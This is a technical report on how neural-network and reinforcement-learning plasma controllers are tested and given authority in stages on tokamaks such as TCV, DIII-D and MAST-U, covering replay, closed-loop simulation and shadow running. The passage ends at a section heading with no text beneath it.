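# Shadow running and staged commissioning of learned controllers on tokamaks

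## How a tokamak is controlled, and what it means to give a controller authority

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vacuum vessel in which magnetic fields hold hydrogen hot enough for its nuclei to fuse. At such temperatures the gas becomes a plasma, which means that electrons come loose from their nuclei, so the gas conducts electricity and magnets can push it. The plasma moves too fast for a human operator to control, so computers do it. Engineers have traditionally written the control rules by hand. In the 2020s several teams began to replace some of these rules with neural networks trained on simulated plasmas, and each team had to decide how much of a real machine to let the network control, and when.

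One cautious approach is to give a learned controller authority in stages. First, the network computes commands, which the machine records but does not carry out. Then it drives some of the actuators within limits. Finally, it closes the control loop alone. Published accounts of the campaigns on TCV in Switzerland, DIII-D in California and KSTAR in South Korea describe no formal programme of this kind. This report uses the three stages to organise what the teams did, though some campaigns skipped a stage or did not report it.

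### A discharge from start to finish

Tokamaks run in pulses, called discharges or shots. Walker, De Vries and colleagues use DIII-D as the typical case in *Introduction to Tokamak Plasma Control*. One set of coils first sets up a strong, steady field along the ring. A valve puffs in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, while the current in a coil at the centre of the ring climbs to its maximum. At time zero the power supply drives that current down fast, and the changing magnetic flux creates an electric field that ionises the gas, turning it into plasma. The central coil and the plasma then act like the two windings of a transformer, so a current flows around the ring through the plasma as long as the coil current keeps ramping. On DIII-D this plasma current rises for about a second, holds steady for about four seconds and falls over another second. Meanwhile, beams of fast neutral atoms,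 and often microwaves, heat the plasma. The poloidal field coils, another set, shape the plasma's cross-section and keep it off the wall.

The plasma control system (PCS) consists of the real-time computers and software that turn measurements into commands for power supplies, gas valves and heating systems. Some of these commands are feedforward, so operators fix them before the discharge and they do not respond to measurements. Feedforward alone is not enough, because the numerical models used to plan the coil currents are inexact and unexpected disturbances always occur during a discharge (De Tommasi, 2018, *Plasma Magnetic Control in Tokamak Devices*). The PCS therefore also uses feedback, which compares measurements with targets and corrects the difference.

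### Fast loops and slow loops

The usual feedback rule is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. If e(t) is the error, the requested value minus the measured one, the command is

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(t)dt + Kd·de(t)/dt

The proportional term responds more strongly to larger errors, but too high a gain Kp makes the loop unstable. The integral term adds up past errors to remove a lasting offset. If an actuator is stuck at its limit, however, the sum keeps growing and the loop later overshoots, a fault called windup. The derivative term damps the motion but amplifies measurement noise. Walker (2022), in *Introduction to the Science of Control*, describes the PID controller as simple and tunable, but notes that good gains are hard to find when each actuator affects several quantities at once.

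Every tokamak needs at least three feedback loops, for the plasma current, the radial position and the vertical position. The vertical loop is the difficult one because of the vertical instability. Plasmas with a tall, elongated cross-section reach higher pressure than round ones, but the curved field that stretches them also pushes a vertically displaced plasma further in the same direction. A small displacement grows as exp(γt), and Walker and colleagues put the growth rate γ at up to 1,000 per second on some machines. At that rate, unless a coil pushes back, a displacement of 1 mm becomes 2.7 mm after one millisecond and about 15 cm after five.

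Shape control is slower and involves more variables. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (Wai, Boyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical machine as having 10 to 20 coils and at least as many shape parameters, with each coil affecting several of them. Engineers commonly compute a matrix T that relates small changes in coil current to changes in shape, δy = T·δI, and apply its (approximate) inverse to the shape errors. A specific combination of coils then corrects each error, so an engineer can tune one PID loop per error.

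The shape errors can't be measured directly because no instrument survives inside the plasma. Instead, a few hundred sensors around the vessel measure magnetic fields and fluxes, and a computer searches for a distribution of plasma current that fits those readings and satisfies the Grad–Shafranov equation, the condition that magnetic force balances plasma pressure. This is called an equilibrium reconstruction, and it gives the plasma's boundary and position. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports that current real-time codes take 1 to 2 ms for each reconstruction. That is too slow for the vertical loop, which uses a quicker estimate.

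TCV's conventional control system uses a hierarchy of loops. A 50 kHz loop drives a fast coil for vertical stability, 10 kHz loops control position, plasma current and coil currents, and an outer 1 kHz loop corrects the shape.

Heating and pressure change more slowly still. On DIII-D the plasma holds its energy for hundreds of milliseconds. *A general infrastructure for data-driven control design and implementation in tokamaks* (Abbate, Conlin and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that could therefore average its measurements over 50 ms before acting on them. It requested a total beam power, and conventional software worked out how to switch the individual beams to deliver it. Controllers at this level often target normalised beta, the plasma pressure relative to the magnetic pressure, scaled by current, size and field. A poor command at this level leaves time for a correction, which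 a poor command in the vertical loop may not.

PID controllers remain the norm even though control theory has long offered more refined methods. Walker and colleagues attribute this to how tokamaks are operated. Operators want a plasma for a physics experiment, and when a sophisticated controller misbehaves, the machine has to wait while someone who knows the mathematics finds out why. A neural network with tens of thousands of weights does not make that any easier.

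### How a network learns to control a plasma

A learned controller computes its commands with a trained neural network. The operating controller is the conventional one that normally runs the machine. Most recent learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. At each step k, the network, or policy, receives a list of measurements and outputs a command, a simulator computes how the plasma responds, and a formula scores the result with a reward r(k). Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected sum of γᵏ·r(k), where γ (unrelated to the growth rate above) is a number below one that makes earlier rewards count more.

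*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) describes a learned control policy studied only in simulation. The simulated plasma has the dimensions of ITER, the large tokamak under construction in France. The policy receives seven numbers: the present settings of plasma current, beam power and elongation, plus the measured and target values of the stored energy and of the safety factor, which describes the pitch of the field lines. Every half second it adjusts each of the three settings slightly. The reward is the product of two factors, one per target, each equal to 1 at zero error and falling towards 0 as the error grows, so the policy cannot score well by neglecting either target. Training ran for up to 4,000 simulated episodes of 200 seconds each.

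After training, the engineers freeze the weights, so the policy becomes a fixed function from measurements to commands. It still reacts to the plasma, as any feedback law does, but it does not learn during a discharge.

### What a bad command costs, and why simulation does not settle the matter

The worst ordinary outcome is a disruption, in which the plasma loses confinement and dumps its thermal and magnetic energy onto the machine within milliseconds, or up to hundreds of milliseconds on ITER. Walker and colleagues warn that some control failures could do many millions of dollars of damage to ITER even in its first, low-energy phase of operation. Reacting late is of limited use because the heat escapes in a few milliseconds, while the standard countermeasure, injecting a large quantity of particles, takes at least several tens of milliseconds. A plasma that only touches the wall still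 cools down and picks up heavier elements from it. Even a failed discharge that breaks nothing uses up machine time. Walker puts the cost of experimental tuning on present devices at $50,000 to $100,000 a day, and expects that ITER will not permit tuning by trial and error at all.

These are all reasons to do as much as possible in simulation, where results can be good. The frozen policy of Choi and colleagues had a root-mean-square error of 3.17% over 100 pairs of targets on the plasma model used to train it. The error was 5.30% and 4.25% on two plasmas with different heat-transport models, densities and heating conditions, which is evidence that the policy is robust to errors in the modeled physics.

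Testing in simulation covers only the errors that someone thought to include. This simulation left out the dynamics of the physical actuators and the lower-level controllers, and added no random noise to the measured outputs. One of the tests also shows a weakness common to all feedback control, which cannot correct an error in the only sensor that measures the controlled quantity. The team added a constant 50 MJ to the stored-energy reading, with the target at 270 MJ. The policy brought the reading back to about 273 MJ, so the true energy dropped to about 223 MJ. The measured tracking error was small, but the plasma's true energy was 17% below target.

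The simulation gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in its training simulator and on the machine. Subbotin and colleagues observed it in an early DIII-D test, in a discharge with more heating than the reference case. Their controller held the plasma's centre on target, but the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Choi and colleagues call for staged testing in real discharges, beginning at operating points where the actuators have room to move.

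### Authority as a number, and as a set of limits

A controller's authority is the set of actuators it may command, and how far, how fast and for how long. The following formula is a notation made up for comparing the campaigns; none of the teams uses it. For each actuator,

applied command = limits[(1 − λ)·operating command + λ·learned command]

where λ lies between 0 and 1, and "limits" stands for whatever clipping the PCS applies before a command reaches the hardware.

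In shadow running, λ is 0 for every actuator. The learned controller receives live measurements and the PCS records its commands, but the operating controller controls the plasma. Under full authority, λ is 1 for every actuator of the control task, within the machine's ordinary limits and with no conventional loop active alongside the learned controller. Limited authority covers the cases in between, where the learned controller closes a loop but at least one limit is tighter than the operating controller's, or a conventional loop stays active alongside it. The handover is the moment when λ changes, and the control window is the period of the discharge when the learned controller is in command.

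Raising λ from 0 to any larger value closes a feedback loop through the learned controller, which introduces a new risk of instability. De Tommasi notes that two stable systems connected in series always form a stable system, but the same two connected in a feedback loop may not. Walker's lecture gives an example of a system that is stable by itself and under proportional feedback with a gain of 10, but unstable with a gain of 200. The standard stability criterion puts the boundary near 22. Suppose that the operating controller has the gain of 10 and a learned controller amounts to a gain of 200. The loop stays stable during shadow running, however long it lasts. When the two controllers are blended, the effective gain is 10 + 190λ, and the loop becomes unstable once λ passes about 0.06.

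Real campaigns have made little use of such blends. The magnetic controllers on TCV, where in experiments published in 2022 a network took over all the control coils, and on DIII-D went from 0 to 1 in a single step. Caution took other forms, and there are five of them to keep apart:

- Which actuators. λ can be 1 for some and 0 for others. In the DIII-D pressure experiment of Abbate and colleagues, one neutral beam had to stay on for one diagnostic and two more for another, whatever the controller requested.
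- Range. The simulated policy of Choi and colleagues could set the plasma current only between 10 and 16 MA and the beam power between 0 and 100 MW.
- Rate. The same policy could change beam power by at most 5 MW per half-second step, so that going from zero to full power took at least ten seconds.
- Duration. Subbotin and colleagues first gave their controller half a second of a DIII-D discharge, and in a later one three seconds.
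- Conventional loops left on. In the same tests a fast conventional loop for vertical position at first kept running beside the network. Its commands add to the learned ones, so even λ = 1 is not full authority while it runs.

Tighter limits do not always make a test safer. A rate limit on a heating system reduces performance somewhat, but the same limit on a coil that corrects vertical displacements could lose the plasma, because the displacement would outgrow the correction before it arrived. Range limits can also keep a controller from reaching its target. In most of the runs in which Choi and colleagues' policy missed a target, current and beam power had both ended at their upper limits, so neither could be raised to correct the remaining error.

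### An early precedent on COMPASS-D

Neural networks were first used for tokamak feedback in the 1990s, on the COMPASS-D machine at Culham Laboratory in England, with very little authority. *Real-Time Control of a Tokamak Plasma Using Neural Networks*, by Bishop, Haynes and colleagues, describes a network that estimated the plasma's elongation, radial position and vertical position but did not choose the control commands. It took 16 magnetic signals as input and had four hidden units. It was trained on some 2,000 equilibria, each of which had taken a workstation several minutes to compute. The trained network, built in analogue electronics, produced its estimates within tens of microseconds. In shot 9576, the team used only the elongation estimate for feedback. They recorded the two position estimates for later comparison, in effect running them in shadow. The elongation estimate was typically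 off by about 0.07, on values up to around 1.5.

*On-line control of the COMPASS-D tokamak using a neural network* (Windsor, Haynes and colleagues, 1994) describes a later arrangement on the same machine, in which the network's estimate of the height of the plasma's upper edge replaced the existing linear estimator in the vertical loop. The comparison with the programmed height and the circuit that drove the fast amplifier stayed conventional. The network therefore supplied a measurement to a conventional controller, the reverse of a learned controller that relies on a conventional equilibrium reconstruction. The team also checked the electronics against a software simulation fed with recorded signals. Windsor, Todd and colleagues (1997) later reported that the method could reconstruct the boundary with excellent precision, but that sufficiently accurate input signals were hard to obtain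 from the real machine.

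## Tests before the network is connected to a plasma

A newly trained policy is a file of weights that runs inside research software, usually in Python, with random variation still added to its commands. To control a tokamak, it must become a small program that gives the same output for the same input, finishes on time in every cycle and exchanges data correctly with the rest of the PCS. Engineers can check all of these properties without a plasma. The accounts from TCV and DIII-D each describe some of the checks. Much of the detail on the others comes from MAST Upgrade (MAST-U), a tokamak at Culham whose PCS shares its underlying framework with those of DIII-D and KSTAR.

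### Freezing and translating the policy

During training, a policy has to try different commands to discover which ones work. The TCV network produced the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve for each control coil, and the training software drew each command at random from that curve. For use on the machine, the team took the mean as the command and removed the calculation of the standard deviation. They monitored the performance of this noise-free version before deploying it.

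Freezing the weights isn't always enough to keep a controller's behavior fixed. The simulated policy of Choi and colleagues rescales each measurement using averages and spreads accumulated during training, so the team froze those statistics too. If the statistics had kept updating, the same reading could have produced a different command later in the run.

Research software is also poorly suited to control computers. In *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, Marshall, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that the standard Python interface ran their networks slowly and irregularly. It also gave them no control over when the program requested memory from the operating system, and such a request can stall a real-time loop. The TCV team compiled the policy into a self-contained binary that also held the table of control targets over time, so changing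 the targets required a new binary.

On DIII-D, a tool called Keras2C translates networks into C code that the PCS can run. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that the translated code makes heavy use of the stack, a limited area of memory. The file for one translated function can't exceed about 3 MB, and the method scales poorly when many such functions run at once. Another tool avoids the stack but handles only plain layered networks.

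Numerical faults need attention as well. Some of the DIII-D models use functions that contain the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. In single-precision arithmetic, exp(x) exceeds the largest number the computer can store once x passes about 88, and the result becomes infinity. The textbook remedy is to subtract the largest input, m, first:

log Σ exp(xᵢ) = m + log Σ exp(xᵢ − m)

Both sides are equal, but no exponent on the right is above zero. Rothstein and colleagues changed their functions to prevent overflow, and they also bounded the inputs to one model.

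### Run time in the worst case

TCV's control loop runs at 10 kHz, so each cycle lasts 100 µs. Signal processing and logging take half of that, which leaves 50 µs for the policy. The designers chose a network of about 266,000 parameters, small enough to stay in the processor's fast cache. An automated benchmark tested the timing of every compiled policy before deployment.

The benchmark must include the slowest runs, because an average can hide them. On MAST-U, the network predicts the plasma's shape from the coil currents and other measurements. The software changes the inputs slightly and uses the resulting changes in the prediction to calculate the matrix T, which relates coil currents to shape. It then inverts T. With a single network, one request for a prediction and its sensitivities took 50 µs on average on a development machine, half the shape controller's 100 µs cycle. But the slowest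 1% of requests took 190 µs or more. If the loop needed a new answer every cycle, at least a hundred answers a second would arrive late.

The MAST-U design avoids the wait by running the network on separate processor cores. Marshall and colleagues averaged an ensemble of eight networks to improve accuracy. In isolation, 99% of requests to the ensemble finished within 0.93 ms. Inside the full control software, a new matrix arrived only every 5 to 5.6 ms, so the isolated benchmark understated the delay by a factor of more than five. The first matrix inversion took about 80 µs, compared with 8 to 12 µs for later ones, and a benchmark that discards the first call as a warm-up would miss this.

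Heating controllers have more time. In the DIII-D pressure experiment of Abbate and colleagues, each network evaluation took about 1 ms. The controller evaluated three options in sequence, and the team set a 10 ms cycle to leave a margin. Margins vary a lot even on one machine. Rothstein and colleagues list a reinforcement-learning controller that needs 0.8 ms of a 50 ms cycle and a controller for whole plasma profiles that needs 15 ms of a 20 ms cycle.

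### Replaying recorded discharges

In a replay test, the control software receives the recorded measurements of an old discharge as if they were live. Marshall and colleagues replayed two MAST-U discharges, one with a strongly elongated plasma and one with an unusual exhaust geometry. They ran seven configurations in all, varying one or two settings at a time, such as which shape parameters the network could influence. For each configuration, they compared the coil requests from the translated network with those from the original research software.

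Agreement, measured by R² (where 1 is a perfect match), was at least 0.95 in most tests. The team traced the remaining offsets to the test environment. On the machine, every input channel has its own calibration, but the replay software applied one offset and one scale factor to all channels. The resulting small errors added up in the accumulated coil requests. This explanation is plausible, but it means that replay alone could not confirm that the signals would be scaled correctly on the machine.

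A more basic limitation of replay is that a recorded plasma does not respond to commands. Replay applies the policy to a fixed series of measurements, whereas on the tokamak each command changes the next measurement. Replay can therefore show that the code computes the intended function, but not that the function controls a plasma, since a controller with far too high a gain could still reproduce its reference commands perfectly.

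### A simulated plasma behind the real control software

To close the loop without a plasma, engineers connect the PCS to a simulation server, or simserver. *New magnetic real time shape control for MAST* (2013) describes this setup on MAST, the predecessor of MAST-U. The PCS runs as usual, but it exchanges commands and readings with the server through software messages instead of with the hardware. The MAST team could start by replaying archived data, then switch at a chosen time to a simulated plasma, where the controller's commands affected its next measurements. The team then used the settings from this closed-loop part in a real experiment.

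*Development of a Closed Loop Simulator for Poloidal Field Control in DIII-D* describes a simulator with the same two modes, which the DIII-D team used to design and validate a conventional shape controller. According to *Enabling co-simulation of tokamak plant models and plasma control systems*, closed-loop simulation with the PCS has been routine at DIII-D for more than 20 years, and for about a decade at other laboratories that use variants of its PCS. *New Plasma Discharge Development Tools for the DIII-D Plasma Control System* lists KSTAR among the machines whose control algorithms the shared simulation tools can help test.

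A newer simulator, GSevolve, recalculates the balance of forces in the plasma as the plasma changes. According to *Closed-loop simulation with Grad-Shafranov equilibrium evolution for plasma control system development*, it can connect to every version of the DIII-D PCS. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) used it to test a learned shape controller they had trained in another simulator, NSFsim. The controller was trained at 1,000 steps a second and ran at 4,000 in the PCS, and the team saw no loss of performance at the higher rate.

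DIII-D's conventional shape controller was also run in GSevolve with the same targets. When the task was to hold one fixed shape, the learned controller had an average shape error of 4.50 cm and the conventional one 1.87 cm. This result is expected because the conventional controller's settings had been tuned for this operating point, but the comparison is still far more useful than the learned controller's score alone.

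Testing a policy in a second simulator guards against it exploiting quirks of the first, provided the two are independent. Subbotin and colleagues copied GSevolve's model of the coil power supplies into the simulator used to train their earlier DIII-D controller. A mistake in that model would affect both simulators in the same way, so comparing their results would not reveal it.

### Artificial outputs and lost data

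A network's output often goes to another algorithm, which decides how to respond. For example, one DIII-D network predicts the probability that an edge-localised mode (ELM), a burst of heat and particles from the edge of the plasma, will occur within a set time. A separate part of the plasma control system (PCS) chooses the response. Testing that part would be slow if each test had to wait for the network to predict an ELM.

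Rothstein and colleagues therefore provide a debug waveform, a signal that the user draws in advance and can switch on to override the network's prediction. An engineer could, for example, raise the substituted probability from 0 to 1 and check that the receiving algorithm gets the value and reacts as designed. The test doesn't measure the quality of the predictions, but it helps engineers tell a communication fault from a bad model.

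Data can also go missing on the way into the network. In *A packet-level digital hardware twin for commissioning megahertz diagnostic edge AI*, Joung, Dave and colleagues (2026) simulate the path from a DIII-D instrument that samples 64 channels a million times a second, through a network on a dedicated chip, to the PCS. They dropped one data packet containing 20 samples. The software detected the gap in the sample count and, instead of filling it with invented values, marked the two overlapping input blocks, out of 1,717, as invalid. The simulated controller did not have to react, because it reads the result only once per millisecond and newer valid results arrived in time.

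The simulation tested fault handling, not speed. Its median delay of 91.6 µs is a design budget, because the team chose the delays of the individual components. The team plans to continue with recorded discharges, then the physical electronics on a bench, then a test on the DIII-D network without authority over any actuator, and only after that a control experiment. The learned-controller campaigns lack a written staged programme like this one, although it covers a measurement path and the team has so far reported only the first step.

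### Wrong measurements and changed physics

Choi and colleagues tested whether their simulated policy used feedback or had memorised a set of commands for each target. They tried five values of sensor error, including zero and the 50 MJ described earlier. In every run the targets were 270 MJ of stored energy and a safety factor of 3.3, and the error began after 100 seconds. They also used the same sequence of random disturbances, so that only the error differed between runs.

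The table gives averages over the last ten seconds. The true energy follows from subtracting the added error from the reading.

| Error added to reading (MJ) | Final reading (MJ) | True energy (MJ) | Safety factor relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 268 | 318 | 3.1% above |
| −25 | 271 | 296 | 0.7% above |
| 0 | 272 | 272 | 1.2% below |
| +25 | 273 | 248 | 2.9% below |
| +50 | 273 | 223 | 4.2% below |

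The policy passed because it cut beam power and elongation when the reading was too high and raised them when it was too low, which a memorised set of commands would not do. Because it followed the reading, the true energy was up to 18% away from the target, whereas memorised commands would have left it near 270 MJ. Protection against a faulty sensor therefore has to come from a second measurement or a plausibility check.

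The same team tested the policy on two altered plasmas, also in simulation. They changed the heat transport, the density, the conditions near the plasma's edge, and the share of beam power that the plasma absorbs, which was 40% in training and 85% or 100% in the altered plasmas. On the first altered plasma, the policy's error was about the same for targets inside and outside the range used in training. On the second, it was 4.1% inside that range and 5.4% outside it.

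These are good results for such large changes, but all the changes were made at once, so the test can't show which of them the policy tolerates well. The results also come from a single training run, with one simulated episode per target. Averages hide the worst cases, and even on the original plasma, one target in a hundred ended with the safety factor 15% too high.

Policies can also be tested with sensors missing. Sorokin and colleagues trained several policies in NSFsim with randomly chosen magnetic sensors switched off, and replaced each missing reading with its average value. They tested the policies on 120 plasma shapes without the 33 sensors, out of 114, that were out of service on DIII-D. Training with 10% of the sensors missing gave an average shape error of 5.4 cm, and training with 30% missing gave 4.1 cm. At 50% the average improved slightly, to 3.9 cm, but on some shapes the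 policy lost the intended plasma configuration. The team chose the 30% version. A policy trained for exactly those 33 missing sensors did better, at 3.4 cm, but it had not been trained for any other pattern of failures.

### Which faults get through

Most of these tests compare the controller with a known right answer, so they are good at catching a faulty translation, a late result, two swapped channels or a command that destabilises the simulated plasma. They can't catch an error that the test shares with the design, or a situation nobody thought to include.

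Sorokin and colleagues trained a network to control the plasma shape on DIII-D, including the position of the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. For one fixed shape, the X-point was off by 1.03 cm in the NSFsim simulator and 2.76 cm in the GSevolve simulator, but by 6.91 cm on the machine. The average shape error was smaller on the machine than in GSevolve, so a single overall score would have hidden the problem. The team suggests that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings contain a constant offset, which the conventional equilibrium reconstruction compensates for and the network does not. Training had included random sensor noise, which averages out, unlike a constant offset.

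If the explanation is right, recorded data would contain the same offset, and replay might have revealed it. The network has an extra output that estimates the plasma's outline. On recorded DIII-D discharges, this estimate was within 1.2 to 1.4 cm of the conventional reconstruction, averaged over eight points. An average this small can still include a large error at one point.

Faults can also arise between parts that each work as designed. In the DIII-D experiment by Abbate and colleagues, an error in the beam set-up left the equilibrium reconstruction without a measurement it needed, so it produced no pressure profile for almost 0.4 seconds. The software held the last valid values, as designed. Those values were above the target, so the controller kept lowering the beam power even after the true pressure had fallen below the target. Simulating a discharge with the pressure signal cut off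 could have exposed this fault before the experiment.

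## Shadow running: computing commands without applying them

Shadow running feeds live signals to a learned controller without letting it control the plasma. Live signals can differ unexpectedly from recorded and simulated ones, as happened with the interrupted pressure profile on DIII-D. Shadow running takes almost no machine time, because engineers can do it during discharges that serve other experiments. The MAST-U team calls it "piggyback" mode.

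### One set of measurements, two controllers

At the start of each control cycle, the PCS collects the latest measurements and their time stamps. The operating controller and the learned controller each compute a command from these values. A software switch sends the operating controller's command through the safety limits to the power supplies, and the learned controller's command only to the log. The PCS also logs the inputs, the time at which each command became available and the command that reached the hardware. After the shot, engineers put both series of commands on a common clock and compare them.

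Shadow running is harmless only if the learned controller can't delay or crash the software running beside it. The separate processor cores on MAST-U guard against this. Grandin, Mele and colleagues (2026, *Experimental validation of a fast control-oriented, physics-informed surrogate model*) took the same precaution on TCV, running a network for equilibrium reconstruction on a reserved core of the control server.

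The point in the chain where the PCS records commands also matters. Marshall and colleagues logged the coil requests before the machine's safety limits clipped them. After clipping, requests for two and ten times the permitted value look the same.

The log can reveal several kinds of fault:

| Fault | How it appears in the log |
|---|---|
| Missing or stale signal | An input stays exactly constant, or its time stamp falls behind the clock |
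| Wrong units | An input differs from its usual values by a factor such as 1,000 |
| Wrong sign | The learned command rises where the operating command falls, though both should push the same way |
| Late cycle | A command becomes available after its deadline |
| Saturated output | The unclipped command stays at or beyond the actuator's limit |
| Unfamiliar input | A value lies outside the range in the training data |

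Software can catch some of these faults during the shot. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes PACMAN, a framework that hosts several of the machine's networks. It checks whether the equilibrium reconstruction converged, whether measured temperatures are above zero and whether the newest data are too old. If an essential input fails a check, the controller that needs it issues no command, and the operators learn which signal to repair before the next shot. The designers acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad command. A shadow run is a safe way to find out how often a controller would stop issuing commands.

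Engineers also have to choose what to compare the logged commands with. An offline copy of the same network, fed with the logged inputs, should produce the same commands, so a difference points to a fault in the translation or the timing. But if an input has the wrong units in the log, both copies receive the same wrong number and produce the same commands. A comparison with the operating controller could catch that error, because its signal processing has already been shown to work. However, two good controllers may also issue different commands, so a difference in that comparison does not necessarily indicate a fault.

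### The passive runs on MAST-U

The fullest published account of a shadow run comes from MAST-U, but the network there supplies only the matrix that relates plasma shape to coil currents. A conventional feedback rule handles the rest of the control. Without the network, engineers calculate a few such matrices before the shot, and the plasma control system switches between them at set times.

In shots 53974, 53975 and 53976, the conventional matrices controlled the plasma while the new software logged the requests it would have made. Those requests matched the original research software's with an R² above 0.99. The match was closer than in replay, which supports the team's view that the replay software's simplified calibration had caused the earlier offsets. New matrices arrived as often as in replay, at 130 to 144 per full one-second shot.

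However, the published comparison is between the network and its offline copy, not the conventional matrices that were controlling the same plasma. The runs therefore showed that the PCS computed what the designers intended, but not whether the requests were good. The network doesn't account for the currents that a changing plasma induces in the vessel. It also has no live measurement of how the current is distributed inside the plasma, so the team supplied values from earlier discharges. An error from either source would have affected both copies equally.

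### Inputs that differ from the training data

A network can compute exactly the intended function and still give poor commands if its live inputs are unlike those it was trained on, a problem called input-distribution shift. Ross, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, trained the MAST-U networks on simulated plasmas from a library of about 918,000, which they generated from 33 past discharges. They published the distribution of each of the 17 inputs and recommend using these plots to spot live inputs outside the learned range. Checking inputs one at a time can miss unfamiliar combinations, such as two coil currents whose values are each ordinary but never occurred together in training.

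The shift can be present from the first cycle if the training data was processed differently from the live signals. *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on DIII-D, where the team's controllers adjust the plasma's rotation and electron temperature from the centre to the edge. The team trained a model of the plasma on about 16,000 past discharges, using profiles reconstructed after each shot. Those profiles aren't available in time for control, so the PCS uses faster estimates that are noisier and less accurate. The team tried to train the plasma model directly on the fast estimates, but this failed because of the noise and rapid variations.

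Instead, they trained a second network to convert the after-shot profiles into imitations of the live ones, using matched pairs from about 5,000 discharges. The converter predicts both an average and a spread, so it can add realistic noise. During training, the policy received the converted signals, while the simulated plasma and the reward used the cleaner ones. A shadow run would directly test such a converter, because the live inputs should fall within the spread it predicts.

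Another DIII-D team avoided the mismatch by training its predictors only on data that the real-time PCS also receives, according to *Machine learning control for disruption and tearing mode avoidance* (2020).

Shadow running can detect this kind of mismatch because the live signals are the same whichever controller is in command, but it can't detect a shift that the learned controller would cause by steering the plasma into new states.

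### A delay that the comparison hides

Consider the height z of an elongated plasma, measured from its target. The vertical instability pushes the plasma away, and a controller pushes it back in proportion to a measurement that is τ seconds old:

dz/dt = γz − K·z(t − τ)

Take a growth rate γ of 150 per second and a gain K of 300 per second. Without delay, the equation becomes dz/dt = −150z, so a displacement shrinks to about a third in 7 ms. To find the longest delay that the loop tolerates, look for an oscillation e^(iωt) that neither grows nor decays. Substituting it into the equation gives two conditions:

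K·cos(ωτ) = γ and K·sin(ωτ) = ω

Squaring and adding them gives ω = √(K² − γ²), or about 260 radians per second, which is 41 Hz. The first condition then gives the limit:

τ = arccos(γ/K)/√(K² − γ²) ≈ 4.0 ms

The loop is stable with any shorter delay and unstable with any longer one.

Suppose that the operating controller has negligible delay and the learned controller is an exact copy with a 5 ms delay. During the shadow run, the plasma drifts up and down once a second. Two 1 Hz sine waves 5 ms apart differ by at most 2·sin(π × 0.005), or about 3% of their amplitude, so the R² between the two commands would be 0.999. If the delayed copy were controlling the plasma, however, it would set off an oscillation at about 35 Hz that grows tenfold every 60 ms. A displacement of 1 mm would reach 10 cm in about 0.12 seconds, and the plasma would be lost.

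At 35 Hz, the two commands would differ by more than their full amplitude. But the operating controller damps any such oscillation, so the log contains very little of it. Engineers can look for the lag by checking time stamps, or by shifting one series of commands until it best fits the other. Neither method would detect any extra delay between the learned controller and the power supplies, because its commands aren't sent to the supplies during a shadow run.

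The tolerable delay can be shorter in real plasmas than in this example. *Praxist* (2026) gives measured vertical growth rates on MAST-U of 380 to 500 per second. If the gain is again twice the growth rate, the longest tolerable delay is 1.2 to 1.6 ms.

The 5 ms update time of the MAST-U matrices is not necessarily dangerous. A separate conventional loop controls the vertical position, and the shape controller still responds to fresh errors 10,000 times a second, using a matrix that is a few milliseconds old. In a companion paper subtitled *Dynamic validation in closed-loop simulations*, Pentland, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested updating the matrix every 2 ms and every 20 ms. The controlled parameters stayed within about a centimetre of their targets in both cases. The simulations assumed that each new matrix was available immediately, so they did not test the effect of the time needed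 to calculate it.

Delay is easier to test in a closed-loop simulation than in a shadow run. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes such a test for EXL-50U, a spherical tokamak in China, with 2 ms of delay and realistic measurement noise added to the simulated loop. The policy kept the plasma within safe limits, though the plasma's vertical position oscillated moderately.

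### Other ways in which the comparison can mislead

A well-controlled plasma also gives little information about the learned controller's gain. The operating controller keeps the plasma close to its target, so the errors are small. The part of the learned controller's command that depends on the gain is therefore small too, and measurement noise and the large steady coil currents can hide it.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because two controllers can request quite different currents and produce the same shape. MAST-U has ten shaping coils, and its networks predict seven shape parameters, so at least three independent combinations of small changes in coil current leave all seven parameters unchanged.

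Some controllers will seem to agree with the operating controller because they can request only a limited change from the present actuator setting. The simulated policy of Choi and colleagues receives the present beam power as an input and can change it by at most 5 MW per step. In a shadow run, that input would be the power set by the operating controller at every step, so the policy's request would always be within 5 MW of the actual power, even if the policy would have raised the power to 100 MW once in command.

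Controllers with a memory raise a related problem. The policy of Sonker and colleagues, for example, uses a running summary of recent measurements and actuator settings. In a shadow run, engineers could update this summary with the commands the machine applied, but it would then describe the real plasma under another controller's decisions. If they instead used the commands the policy computed, the summary would combine real measurements with commands the machine never applied.

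Shadow running can also cause integral windup. If the learned controller targets a slightly different position from the operating controller, its commands can't correct the resulting error, so its integral term keeps growing. The logged command then saturates, though it might never do so with the loop closed. Engineers can freeze or reset the integral, but they are then testing a slightly different controller.

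A series of commands can be weak evidence about the controller that produced it, as an experiment outside fusion shows. In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025), a learned controller reduced the drag on a blunt object in a turbulent flow. When the team replayed the same commands in a new run that began from a different state, the drag reduction deteriorated markedly and the flow did not settle. The commands had worked only because each responded to the flow at that moment.

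In a conference poster, Brown and Bardoczi describe a controller for DIII-D that adjusts the gas flow to keep two layers of the plasma rotating at sufficiently different speeds. A network estimates the difference in speed, and a PID rule sets the flow. In offline tests, the controller produced commands similar to those that had kept earlier discharges stable, and the team takes this as a demonstration that it is ready for use. The similarity makes a gross error unlikely, but it doesn't show that the loop would be stable. Their tuning of the gains on a learned model of the plasma's response is more relevant to stability.

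### Faults that appeared when the loop closed

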